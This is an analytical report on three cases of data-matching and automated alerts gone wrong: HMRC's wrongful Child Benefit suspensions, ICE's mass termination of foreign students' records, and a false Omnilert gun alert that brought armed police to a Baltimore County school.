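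The sums involved make the case for suspending payments before giving notice look weak. Child Benefit comes to about £37 a week for the average family. Paying the roughly 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.5 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. Suspending everyone's payments for that month withheld about £2.3 million from eligible families. HMRC puts the savings from the rollout at £60 million, so giving everyone a month's notice would have reduced them by about 2.5%. Unlike a thief with access to a bank account, ineligible claimants could not take much more in another four weeks, and some had supposedly been abroad for years already.

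### Who approved the changes

HMRC's operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the payroll check and lengthened the letter at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC told its internal auditors that the staff had "felt empowered" to make such decisions at their level. The exercise had no Senior Responsible Owner, the British government's term for the officer responsible for a project, and no committee was responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine work. The auditors reported in December 2025 that nobody had formally assessed what the changes might do or how much risk HMRC was willing to take.

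The people at the workshop faced a staff shortage and had a pilot that HMRC considered a success. They may have seen the payroll check as a matter of workflow, because it would still happen eventually. They were not necessarily careless, but someone who had to answer for the whole exercise would have had more reason to ask how claimants would manage until the check was done.

HMRC had considered the effect on eligible claimants before the rollout. In its equality assessment, it said that fewer than 1% of recipients would be affected and that proving their eligibility would be a small administrative burden. It compared this with asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which would have troubled far more people. But 1% of recipients is up to 69,000 families, and proving eligibility is not a small burden for a family whose payments have already stopped.

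A cross-government board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, might have caught the change. It reviews data sharing under the Digital Economy Act, the law under which HMRC got the travel data. HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April 2025, moved the payroll check in May, asked in June to make the arrangement permanent, and received final approval in July. The board was reviewing results from a process that HMRC had already decided to change, and HMRC did not tell the board about the change.

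HMRC holds that the board approves the sharing of data and that each department decides what to do with the matches afterwards. The National Audit Office agrees that the board's remit did not include detailed oversight of enquiries, and that HMRC had no duty to report changes made after the pilot. But the board was supposed to judge whether the sharing was proportionate, which seems hard to do without knowing what would happen to the people matched. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks departments to declare them once a year.

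HMRC also had a chance to catch the problem itself. From August to mid-September it opened only about 2,000 enquiries, which could have served as a second trial, but about 1,750 of them were still open when it began to speed up. New enquiries rose from 268 in the week of 8 September to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, says that HMRC learned of the problem in mid-October and told ministers late that month. HMRC's busiest week of suspensions therefore came after it knew something was wrong. It stopped opening new cases at the end of October, with about 14,700 matches still waiting.

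HMRC counted calls, which rose from early October, but it had no targets or direct measures for how claimants were faring. Compliance teams shared information every week. When an MP asked whether they had raised the wrongful suspensions, Tomlinson replied that HMRC does not routinely publish such material.

Parliament easily found someone to question afterwards. Marks apologised in November, and at a hearing in January 2026 the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called the affair an "egregious error", according to GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*. In Bovens's terms, the forum went first to the person at the top, and it got explanations, figures and a new process within months. The courts in Michigan took much longer. The lack of an owner mattered earlier, in May 2025, when a question from someone senior could have kept thousands of families from losing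 payments.

### Why the error rate kept changing

At the January hearing, Marks told MPs that HMRC had confirmed about 1,109 of the 23,794 claimants (about 5%) as ineligible. By the end of February, it had confirmed claimants as ineligible in 41% of closed cases. The September 2026 letter gives running totals, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
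|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| March | 14,000 | 9,600 | 41% | 200 |
| July (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

The share of claimants found ineligible rose mostly because of the order in which HMRC closed cases. In November it closed about 8,800 cases and found only about 400 of the claimants ineligible. These cases were easy to close because the payroll check cleared some claimants automatically, and others could now confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. Parents still living in the UK had a strong reason to call if their payments had stopped, but those who had moved abroad had little to gain from calling. HMRC could close the cases of those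 who didn't respond only when the time for replying ran out, and it had extended that time by four weeks. In January and February it closed about 9,500 cases and found roughly nine in ten of the claimants ineligible.

So the 8% was accurate for closed cases but a very poor guide to the open ones. At the end of December HMRC had found 1,000 people ineligible and had 10,000 cases open, so the final ineligible share could be anywhere from 4%, if all the open cases turned out eligible, to 46%, if none did. These totals showed that HMRC had suspended more eligible families than ineligible ones, since it had already found that 12,800 of the 23,800 were eligible, but they were not enough to estimate how many claimants had left the country.

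But MPs did not have those totals in January. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that Marks told them 17,048 payments had resumed by the end of December. That left 5,637 cases open. Even if all those claimants had been ineligible, the final share could not have exceeded 28%. It was 39%, so the order in which HMRC closed the cases cannot be the whole explanation.

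HMRC had also miscounted by including cases that it assessed at the outset but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarizes a letter from Marks in March. The number of claimants confirmed as eligible by December has been revised to 12,800. The letter also raised the number of cases in Northern Ireland to about 800, from the 346 that Tomlinson had given Parliament. An accurate count would have spared HMRC some of the criticism it got in January, because the error made its matching look worse than it was.

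HMRC overestimated how many cases would prove ineligible. In mid-November, when the suspensions were already under heavy criticism, it still predicted 64% in an internal report. Marks wrote that month that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found non-compliance, but the auditors later put the figure at 61%. Appeals and late evidence may explain the difference, since they tend to move people from ineligible to eligible.

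The 39% is much more reliable than the early figures, but it isn't an exact measure of how many people had emigrated, because HMRC ends payments when a claimant does not reply. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported in January that the claimants in the cases still open had not responded. Those cases later produced about 90% of the findings of ineligibility, so many of the 9,300 findings were probably made because the claimant did not reply.

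A claimant's failure to reply is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Michigan. The British claimants were missing a payment they had received until that month, whereas many of those in Michigan had stopped claiming long before. Someone who has moved abroad is also less likely to see or answer a letter sent to a British address. But a person may also fail to reply because they are ill or unable to get through 14 pages of questions. The number of claimants counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300 between March and July as people asked HMRC to reconsider.

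There were also errors in the other direction. The National Audit Office thinks that confirmation by telephone probably lowered the standard of evidence, and HMRC says this is why the rollout found a smaller share of ineligible claimants than the pilot did. That may be part of the reason, but the five-year search may also have contributed, because it gave people who had been away more time to come back before HMRC wrote to them.

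### The new process, compensation and savings

HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026. It now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments, then waits another month before making a decision. Suspension still serves as a prompt to reply, but only for people who did not answer the letter. HMRC again checks payroll records first, and the Home Office searches ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flight records. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. It asks for two pieces of evidence instead of four, and since April claimants have been able to send them online.

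HMRC also limited new cases to 50 a week at first and 100 a week from the second half of April, while a separate team checked how staff had handled each one. It must have raised the limit well above 100 by the summer, because it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July. HMRC has since made a directorate that specialises in customer service responsible for the process, and a working group led by a director now oversees the compliance work.

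Marks reports that almost half of the cases closed under the new process were ineligible, compared with 39% for the first rollout. The new targeting should be better, and half is about what one would expect with the payroll check restored. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of the 4,100 cases, so this too is an early rate, and the final one could be quite different.

Eligible families got their payments back with arrears, but to receive compensation they had to show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC cites this and the low number of complaints as signs that claimants had a better experience than the coverage suggested. The small payouts are weak evidence of that, because fewer than one in 250 eligible families received compensation, and a parent who has just spent weeks proving where they live may not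 want to start another claim. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. It could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average, but at the end of December it had still not confirmed the eligibility of about 1,600 of them, at least two months after their payments stopped.

The estimated saving of £60 million is about £6,300 per ineligible claim, or more than three years of average payments. It therefore seems to include payments that HMRC expects it would otherwise have continued. On that method, stopping payments to an eligible parent who never answered the letter also counts as a saving. HMRC had expected £128 million in the first year, and Marks now says the five-year total will fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024. One proposal for making up the shortfall is to search a longer period of travel, this time with a safeguard against absences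 that predate the claim.

Even so, the savings are large compared with the cost. HMRC expected to spend £28 million over five years on this and some smaller Child Benefit checks, and the cheap fixes it has since made would have prevented much of the harm. This supports the auditors' conclusion that HMRC should keep trying new methods. *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, a National Audit Office statement issued with the report, quotes the office's head, Gareth Davies, as saying that HMRC should not be discouraged but must apply what it has learned. The statement puts the number of eligible claimants who lost payments without warning at "over 8000", which excludes the 5,327 who lost payments in the same way but were later cleared by the payroll check.

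Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending in the House of Commons, also praised the pilot and called the rollout "poorly managed", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. The committee's own inquiry, announced in *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), took written evidence until 3 July 2026 and appears not to have produced a report by early December. In a recommendation that closely fits the May 2025 workshop, the National Audit Office said that if HMRC cannot staff an exercise as planned, it should reassess the risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to go ahead. Marks has accepted all of the audit office's recommendations.

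## The mass termination of foreign students' records in the United States

In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which enforces immigration law inside the country, terminated the records of about 5,500 foreign students after running students' names through a police database. ICE worked from lists, and one official approved the termination of 735 records within fifteen minutes. HMRC's staff had at least opened each Child Benefit enquiry individually. ICE did not warn the students. It restored the records about a month later, after judges around the country began ordering it to, but some of the damage lasted.

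The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) contains much of the evidence on how ICE terminated the records. The hearing took place on 29 April 2025, and the plaintiff was Akshar Patel, a student about two weeks from graduating. Judge Ana Reyes had ordered the government to hand over its emails about Patel, and she questioned Andre Watson, the ICE official who had sent the list with Patel's name on it.

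### Visas, status and records

A visa allows a person to travel to the United States and seek entry. *Status* is the permission to remain after arriving. F-1 status, the usual kind for university students, lasts through the course and any authorised practical training afterwards. The visa can expire during that time without affecting the status. Patel had no valid visa by April 2025 because he had entered on a tourist visa, legally changed to student status, and remained after the tourist visa expired.

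The State Department issues and revokes visas. ICE runs the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), the database in which universities report whether their foreign students are enrolled and following the rules. The regulations limit how a student can lose status, as Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* in March 2026. Students fail to maintain status if, for example, they work without permission, give the government false information, or are convicted of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. The government can also terminate status if it revokes certain waivers, if a member of Congress introduces a private bill to give the person permanent residence, or if it publishes a notice and acts for reasons of security, diplomacy or public safety, but neither set of grounds includes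 a dismissed misdemeanour charge.

ICE rarely ended a student's record on its own initiative before 2025. A government witness in *Bushireddy* said it had done so about six times in 2024, and that such terminations had historically been for emergencies, such as a school reporting that a student had guns or was threatening to kill a teacher.

### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

Watson's staff called the new effort the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative". Watson testified that the instruction came from the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, and that the initiative did not exist in writing.

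Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, spent two to three weeks running just under 1.3 million names in batches through the National Crime Information Center database, which police forces use to share records. The database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged or convicted. More than 16,000 names, about 1.2%, matched a record. Staff then checked whether each student was the person in the police record, which left just over 6,400 names.

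That check was worth doing, since it appears to account for most of the 60% fall in the number of names. It also seems to have worked well, as a later review found only 23 false matches, presumably among the 6,400, or about one in 280. If the aim was to find students with an entry in the police database, the final list had a precision above 99%.

ICE recorded the reason for the terminations as failure to maintain status, but nobody outside the government knows how many of the 6,400 students had failed to maintain it. The administration had claimed that many of them had committed crimes. Axios' *Trump administration can't yank foreign students' visas, judge says* (2025) reports that Judge Jeffrey White, who heard several of the lawsuits in California, wrote that many of the plaintiffs in those cases had committed none. Both could be true, because students whose charges had been dismissed had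 more reason to sue than students with serious convictions. The court cases therefore probably make the list look worse than it was. Watson said that his staff had sorted the hits by charge and outcome, so the government could presumably say how many entries recorded a conviction.

### Fifteen minutes or a day

ICE approved the terminations fifteen minutes after the State Department replied to it and nearly 23 hours after it had sent the department the names, according to the emails that Reyes went through at the hearing. Accounts differ over which of these periods the approval took and which agency gave it. Watson sent the 735 names to the State Department at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April, for "any action deemed appropriate". An official there replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day, after sorting the students by whether they had valid visas. The official asked how ICE wanted the department to prioritise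 revoking the valid visas, and requested that ICE terminate the SEVIS records of the students who had none. At 3:50 p.m. a division chief under Watson gave the instruction to terminate the records of all the students.

So the State Department took 22 hours and 37 minutes, and ICE took fifteen minutes. The times on the emails show that a later order by White, quoted by the magazine Reason, was wrong to attribute the fifteen minutes to the State Department. Reyes thought the instruction had come from Robert Hammer, the senior official in charge of the effort, until Watson corrected her. The government had blacked out information identifying the division chief and gave the name only because Reyes insisted on having it before the hearing ended.

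The chief also went further than the State Department had asked. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* says the department directed ICE to terminate the records of both groups, and Watson had testified the same. But when Reyes questioned Watson about the email, he agreed that he could not see any such request for the students with valid visas. At least on this list, ICE itself decided to terminate those students' records.

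Fifteen minutes allows 1.2 seconds for each of the 735 names, which is also the average time that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim they denied. The State Department's interval allowed 111 seconds per name if one person worked through the night, or 32 seconds if that person started at nine the next morning. More people would have had more time for each name, but the department may not have needed it, because its official wrote that staff had "run the delta data against our systems". This sounds like a second computer match to find out who had a valid visa.

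A manager who approves a list does not normally repeat the work of the people who compiled it, so the division chief's 1.2 seconds would matter much less if someone had already examined each case properly.

### "There was no process"

Watson maintained that staff had examined each record in a "case-by-case review". Reyes had already told the government's lawyer that "there was no process", only an email with the names and another "saying 'get rid of them all.'"

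The staff had time to look at individual records. Ten people working for two weeks have 800 hours, and twenty working for three weeks have 2,400, which comes to between three and nine minutes for each of the 16,000 hits. This estimate leaves out the contractors' help and the time it took to run the names. A few minutes is enough to compare two dates of birth and check how a charge was resolved.

In the cases that reached court, checking how the charge ended would have been enough to raise doubts. Patel was flagged for a November 2018 arrest for reckless driving. His spreadsheet entry included the words "case dismissed", and he had disclosed the matter to government agencies at least twice. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate, had a 2023 shoplifting charge that was dismissed after she took an awareness course and did community service. Her entry included the word "DISMISSED".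 When the government found the match for Manoj Mashatti, a data engineer whom police had arrested for drunk driving in 2022, it did not know the outcome of his case, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026). Mashatti, a prosecutor's office or a court could have told ICE that the charge had been dismissed.

The review may not have spared anybody. Watson testified that the State Department sent back all of the names. The 6,400 names exceed the estimated 5,500 terminations by about 900. An official may have decided to spare some of those people, but they may instead have already left the country or finished their courses.

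Reyes's remark therefore seems largely right about the decision to terminate, though slightly harsh about how ICE matched the records. ICE had a process to confirm that the Patel in the police record was the student at the university. When Reyes asked whether anyone had considered if Patel should still be in the country, Watson replied that staff had scrutinised each record "based on the criminal history". That does not answer her question, because a criminal history ends a student's status only if it meets the test in the regulations.

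There was no urgency to excuse this. Patel's arrest was more than six years old. Watson described the terminations as a "red flag" to prompt a check on whether students were still complying with the rules. Reyes pointed out that ICE could have written to the universities and asked them to check. That would have taken the government almost no effort, and students with dismissed charges could have replied before they lost anything.

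### A decision split between offices

Bovens's problem of many hands usually refers to people within one organisation. In this case, the work passed through two federal departments and then to the universities, and each office could assume that another had considered the student's right to stay.

| Who | What they did | What they left unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Watson's division at ICE | Matched names, checked identities and sent lists to the State Department | Whether a police record justified any action |
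| State Department | Sorted students by visa, revoked over 3,000 visas and asked ICE to end other students' records | Whether students without a valid visa had lawful status |
| Division chief at ICE | Gave the instruction to end every record on the list | Which legal ground applied to each student |
| ICE's student visa office | Changed the records in SEVIS | Whether the stated reason was true |
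| Universities | Told students and decided whether they could attend class | Whether the student had to leave the country |

Patel's case shows how gaps between offices could produce a termination that nobody had properly justified. ICE sent his name to the State Department because of the police record. The State Department sent it back because his visa had already expired and there was nothing to revoke. He could lawfully stay in the country without a current visa. ICE then ended his record, citing "failure to maintain status, criminal hit and/or visa revocation", although he had maintained his status and nobody had revoked his visa.

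The government's lawyer, Johnny Walker, told Reyes that the reason chosen was "not necessarily the right one". Somebody had picked it from a drop-down menu, and Walker did not know whether that person was an employee or a contractor. His best guess was that the person picked it because it was the only option with a text box for mentioning the police hit. It was also the option for students who had broken the terms of their stay. According to the department's website, such students had no grace period and had to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately.

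In court, the government argued that ending a SEVIS record did not end anyone's status, and Walker confirmed that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout. That may well be legally correct, since by the government's account only an immigration judge or the immigration benefits agency can generally end a student's status. But the argument is hard to reconcile with what the government told universities and students. In the State Department's manual, SEVIS is "the definitive record" of student status, and a university official who saw a terminated record had little reason to think the student could stay.

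Students mostly learned of the terminations from their universities. Patel's lawyer represented about 125 students and knew of none who had received notice beforehand. Bushireddy learned of her termination a day after it happened, in a letter from the University of Texas that did not say which criminal record was involved. She had to guess that it was the shoplifting charge.

### Getting the records back

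Patel sued on 11 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online entry *Patel v. Lyons*, Reyes held a hearing on 16 April and told ICE to restore his record without waiting for her written order. That order, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), barred ICE from changing the record solely because of the 2018 arrest. It applied only to Patel and only to that reason for termination. By the end of April, hundreds of plaintiffs had brought about 60 such cases, but thousands of affected students had not sued.

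The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump* reports that on 25 April the government told the courts it would reactivate the records of the plaintiffs and others in the same position while it wrote a policy. The plaintiff in that case had his record terminated on 28 March, so the correction took about four weeks, compared with years for the people whom Michigan had wrongly accused of fraud. One reason for the difference is that the students were not asking for money but for ICE to restore a database entry, which a judge can order within days.

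The new policy, released on 26 April, allowed ICE to terminate a student's record once it had confirmed that the State Department had revoked the student's visa. ICE guidance from 2010 had generally been taken to mean that students kept their records in that situation, so the policy made some terminations easier. It did not mention police hits, and Walker would not rule out their use.

Two judges then disagreed about whether students still needed protection. In May 2025 a judge refused Bushireddy a preliminary injunction because the government's assurances had removed the urgent harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bushireddy v. Lyons*. On 22 May White granted one that covered affected students nationwide. He reasoned that students whose records ICE had restored did not know whether ICE would cancel them again, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump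 administration from terminating international student visas* (2025). White also found that ICE could not undo the disruption to their education and jobs by backdating the restoration. His view seems better, since ICE had offered assurances about particular students and old arrests but had accepted no general limit on its power.

EIG Law's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration From Terminating Foreign Student Immigration Status* quotes White as writing that officials had "likely exceeded their authority" as well as acting arbitrarily. In an earlier order, he had found that none of ICE's grounds for ending the first plaintiff's record matched the regulation. The question of authority matters more than haste, because the terminations would have been just as unlawful if ICE had spent an hour on each student and still treated a dismissed charge as a failure to maintain status. More time might have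 helped only if someone had used it to check the regulation.

The government appealed in July 2025 and asked for a stay of the injunction during the appeal. On 22 August White granted part of the request. The Clearinghouse credits this ruling to the appeals court, but White described it as his own in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following Limited Remand* (2025). He kept the injunction nationwide, although the Supreme Court had recently restricted nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA*. He read that decision as still allowing nationwide relief under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies.

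White rewrote the injunction to match in November. The government may not arrest or transfer the affected students unless it has important new information unrelated to the reasons for the original terminations. It may not impose any legal disadvantage because of those terminations. If a student is maintaining status, the government needs White's approval to cancel the restored record for a reason outside the regulations.

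The government dropped its appeal in February 2026, which left the injunction in place but meant that the appeals court never ruled on ICE's authority. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *S.Y. v. Noem*, which covers a related case, reports that the two sides then began settlement talks and were still agreeing to extensions at the end of May.

Individual students kept winning final judgments in 2026. Reyes ruled for Patel in February, Sooknanan ruled for Bushireddy in March, and Mashatti won in July. A South Dakota judge found that the government could not identify any regulation allowing it to terminate a researcher's record over a dismissed drunk-driving charge and a traffic violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026).

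In several of these cases, the government argued that restoring the student's record left the court nothing to decide. Reyes had some sympathy for this argument in April 2025, saying she was not sure what else she could do for Patel. Courts have since rejected it almost unanimously. If they had accepted it, ICE could have terminated thousands of records and restored them when students sued, without a court ever ruling on whether it had acted lawfully.

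### What the courts could not repair

ICE could set a record back to "active", backdated to the termination, but it told the courts that it could not delete the history. Anyone who opens Bushireddy's record can still see that ICE terminated and later restored it. A future official might read that as a correction, or as a sign that something was once wrong.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages, so students who won under it could not use it to recover lost wages or tuition. The federal Privacy Act lets people sue over inaccurate government records, but it covers only citizens, permanent residents and nationals of certain designated countries, which do not include India. Patel's lawyers asked in March 2026 for the government to pay their fees, and the two sides had not settled the matter by June. Students who left the country when their universities told them to may have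 gained little from having their records restored.

The most serious remaining harm is the loss of visas. After ICE sent its lists, the State Department revoked more than 3,000 visas, and it apparently did not reinstate them when ICE restored the records. These students may stay and study, but if they go home for a holiday or to see a sick parent, they need a new visa to return. When Sooknanan raised this, a government lawyer answered that nobody was preventing Bushireddy from going home and that she simply had to get another visa. That requires an interview at a consulate and possibly a long wait, and courts generally will not review the decision.

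Judges can do little about the revocations either. In August 2026 a court dismissed a challenge from two Canadian investors, who alleged that the State Department had revoked their visas under a policy of checking visa holders against the same police database. LAW.co's *Patel v. Rubio* (2026) explains that Congress has barred courts from reviewing visa revocations except when the government is trying to remove the person from the country. A student who still has lawful status may never be in removal proceedings. The courts could therefore make ICE explain and reverse its part of the joint operation, but the State Department's revocations stayed in force without the department having to justify them to a judge.

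## A cancelled gun alert that still brought armed police to a Baltimore County school

On 20 October 2025, school safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewed an automated gun alert, decided there was no threat and cancelled it, all within about two minutes. Police still arrived at the school 17 minutes later, with guns drawn, and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos. Unlike ICE, which had ended thousands of student records without anyone properly considering whether it should, Baltimore County had authorised reviewers who considered the alert and judged it correctly. But the school's principal had received the same alert and missed the cancellation.

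### From 7:04 to 7:23

Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, waiting for a ride home. The school's security cameras feed Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches video for objects resembling firearms. It put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a later lawsuit that Matthews (2026) describes in *What is Omnilalert?*

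The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a county police facilitator who works with schools. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

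Allen told a local television station that "like eight cop cars" came. The lawsuit alleges that officers ordered four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun, and PC Gamer reports that they noticed a blue Doritos bag in a bin about three minutes later.

Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, enough time for several phone calls, so haste doesn't explain why armed police still came. If the gun had been real, 19 minutes would have been a dangerously slow response. If the safety office had confirmed the alert, it would presumably have reached the police by about 7:06, so a first report at 7:17 was a sign that something had gone wrong.

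### Who could cancel the alert, and who could pass it on

Two groups are supposed to review an alert before it reaches the police. Omnilert's monitoring staff review what the software flags and forward some of it. The district's Department of School Safety then validates or cancels each alert and calls the police only about those it validates. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", in the district's words.

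So the principal had no part in deciding whether the gun was real, and the procedure did not call for a report to the resource officer. But the principal had the picture and knew a police officer to call. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a state investigation. The reviewers' decision reached people's phones as another text message, which apparently did not remove the image they already had.

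The principal told investigators about watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, speaking with police, and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds. It is unclear whether the principal tried to reach the safety staff before calling the resource officer. If so, the principal tried roughly the right route and could not get through. The lawsuit alleges that the principal failed to acknowledge the cancellation and sent the officer a screenshot.

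The police department's part has received less attention. One of its employees had helped to cancel the alert, and ten had received it, yet no published account mentions the resource officer or the precinct checking with any of them. Patrol officers set out in response to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that left out that the report came from software and that reviewers had already rejected it. The department says its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire*. This may be fair to the patrol officers, but it is a poor defence of the department, which had better information than it gave them.

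Making a cancellation strictly binding on everybody would be a mistake, because reviewers looking at a few images can be wrong, and someone at the school may see something that the camera cannot. Nobody should have to get permission before telling the police about a gun. At Kenwood, it would probably have been enough to require anyone passing on an Omnilert alert to identify it as one, and to require the precinct to check its status with the safety office while officers were on their way. The original review took two minutes and the police took six to arrive, so the check need not have delayed them. Officers who knew of the cancellation could still have gone to look, but they would have had much less reason to draw their guns.

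### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints. The office can subpoena witnesses and compel school systems and their contractors to produce information, but it can only recommend changes and cannot make arrests, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). In the year to November 2025, it received 583 complaints and escalated only 15 for investigation. It sent its findings on Kenwood to the superintendent in November, about a month after the incident, which was much faster than the courts in Michigan.

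The investigators partly blamed the way people received alerts. Someone who opened the image on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand could easily "overlook the cancellation text message". The investigators also could not confirm that staff had been ready to use the system. The district said it had trained principals and assistant principals in person before switching Omnilert on, but it produced no attendance logs. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once police become involved, which could create dangerous situations.

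The report says that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. It says Omnilert "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". The company had also blamed the way Allen held the bag, along with the lighting and the bag's colours. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it "looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

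Some of the complaints alleged that the software singles out students of colour. Allen is Black, and so are the three friends who later sued with him. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", since it looks only at objects and does not consider race or gender. As reported, that finding is about what the software takes into account, and software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for instance if it handles the contrast between a hand and an object less well for darker skin. Ruling that out would require comparing false alerts across groups of students, and neither the Banner nor WMAR mentions such a comparison. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which the finding on the software does not cover.

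The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- the safety office should review how many people receive alerts;
- staff should use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format;
- school executives and county police should train together on the alert procedure twice a year.

The district said it would adopt them and that the report "affirms the information we provided" after the district's internal review. The district retrained all administrators in November 2025 and now tells principals to take any concern about an alert directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police have reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

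These changes are sensible, but they mostly rely on people remembering their training during a frightening few minutes. Sending alerts to fewer people would be more reliable, but a principal who hears of a real gun two minutes late has two minutes less to lock the doors. None of the reported changes requires the police to check whether an alert is still live before acting on it.

Another Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, on 7 November. They moved students during the search and found no threat (Gwilliam, 2025, *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down another school*). It is unclear whether the safety office had validated that alert.

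### Whether the system worked as designed

Three days after the incident, Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do". Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*.

The claim is mostly right if "the system" means both the software and the people who review its alerts. The software is supposed to flag doubtful objects, and the district's reviewers are supposed to reject the harmless ones. Omnilert's monitoring staff forwarded this image instead of rejecting it, but a school may want them to send doubtful images on for a second opinion.

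But the district bought more than an image classifier. The product also sends messages to phones, and the inspector general found that the way those messages appeared could hide the most important one. The arrangement also included a list of recipients and lacked any check at the precinct. If "the system" means all of this, it was either badly designed or did not work as designed.

Rogers's description suggests that the roles were not very clear. The newspaper paraphrased Rogers as saying that the alert went to administrators and safety officers, "who then worked to verify the alert's validity". Five days later the district said that administrators receive alerts only for awareness. A principal might reasonably have believed that administrators were supposed to help verify alerts.

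### How often the alerts are right

Neither the district nor Omnilert appears to have published a full count of alerts or a measured error rate. The best available figures come from the inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would lead to a call.

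These figures do not establish the false positive rate above 99% that the students claim in their lawsuit. As Matthews points out, some alerts were for replica weapons or for objects that deserved a closer look. Even a real gun may not need a police response if a police officer is carrying it. Nor does a police response confirm that there was a gun, since police may answer a validated alert and find nothing. The precision of the alerts is therefore unknown, though it is probably low because guns in schools are rare.

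The Banner reports thousands of alerts across 165 schools since 2023. More than 99% of them needed no police, and principals were receiving them as awareness messages before anyone in the district had decided which ones needed police.

The public may not get better figures on how often alerts are wrong. The state legislature has ordered a two-year study of how schools can detect weapons and report them rapidly to police. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says that all published reports from the study will omit information about individual schools and school systems because state law protects it. Parents in Baltimore County will therefore not learn from the study how often their district's alerts are wrong.

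### The gun that the cameras missed in Nashville

Missing a gun can be far worse than stopping the wrong student. In January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school had Omnilert's gun detection system under a two-year, $1 million district contract, but the system raised no alert on the gunman's weapon.

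The district blamed the position of the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the weapon had not been visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system", according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. His explanation is plausible, particularly because the software did detect the guns of arriving police officers. A student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has ruled on the claims.

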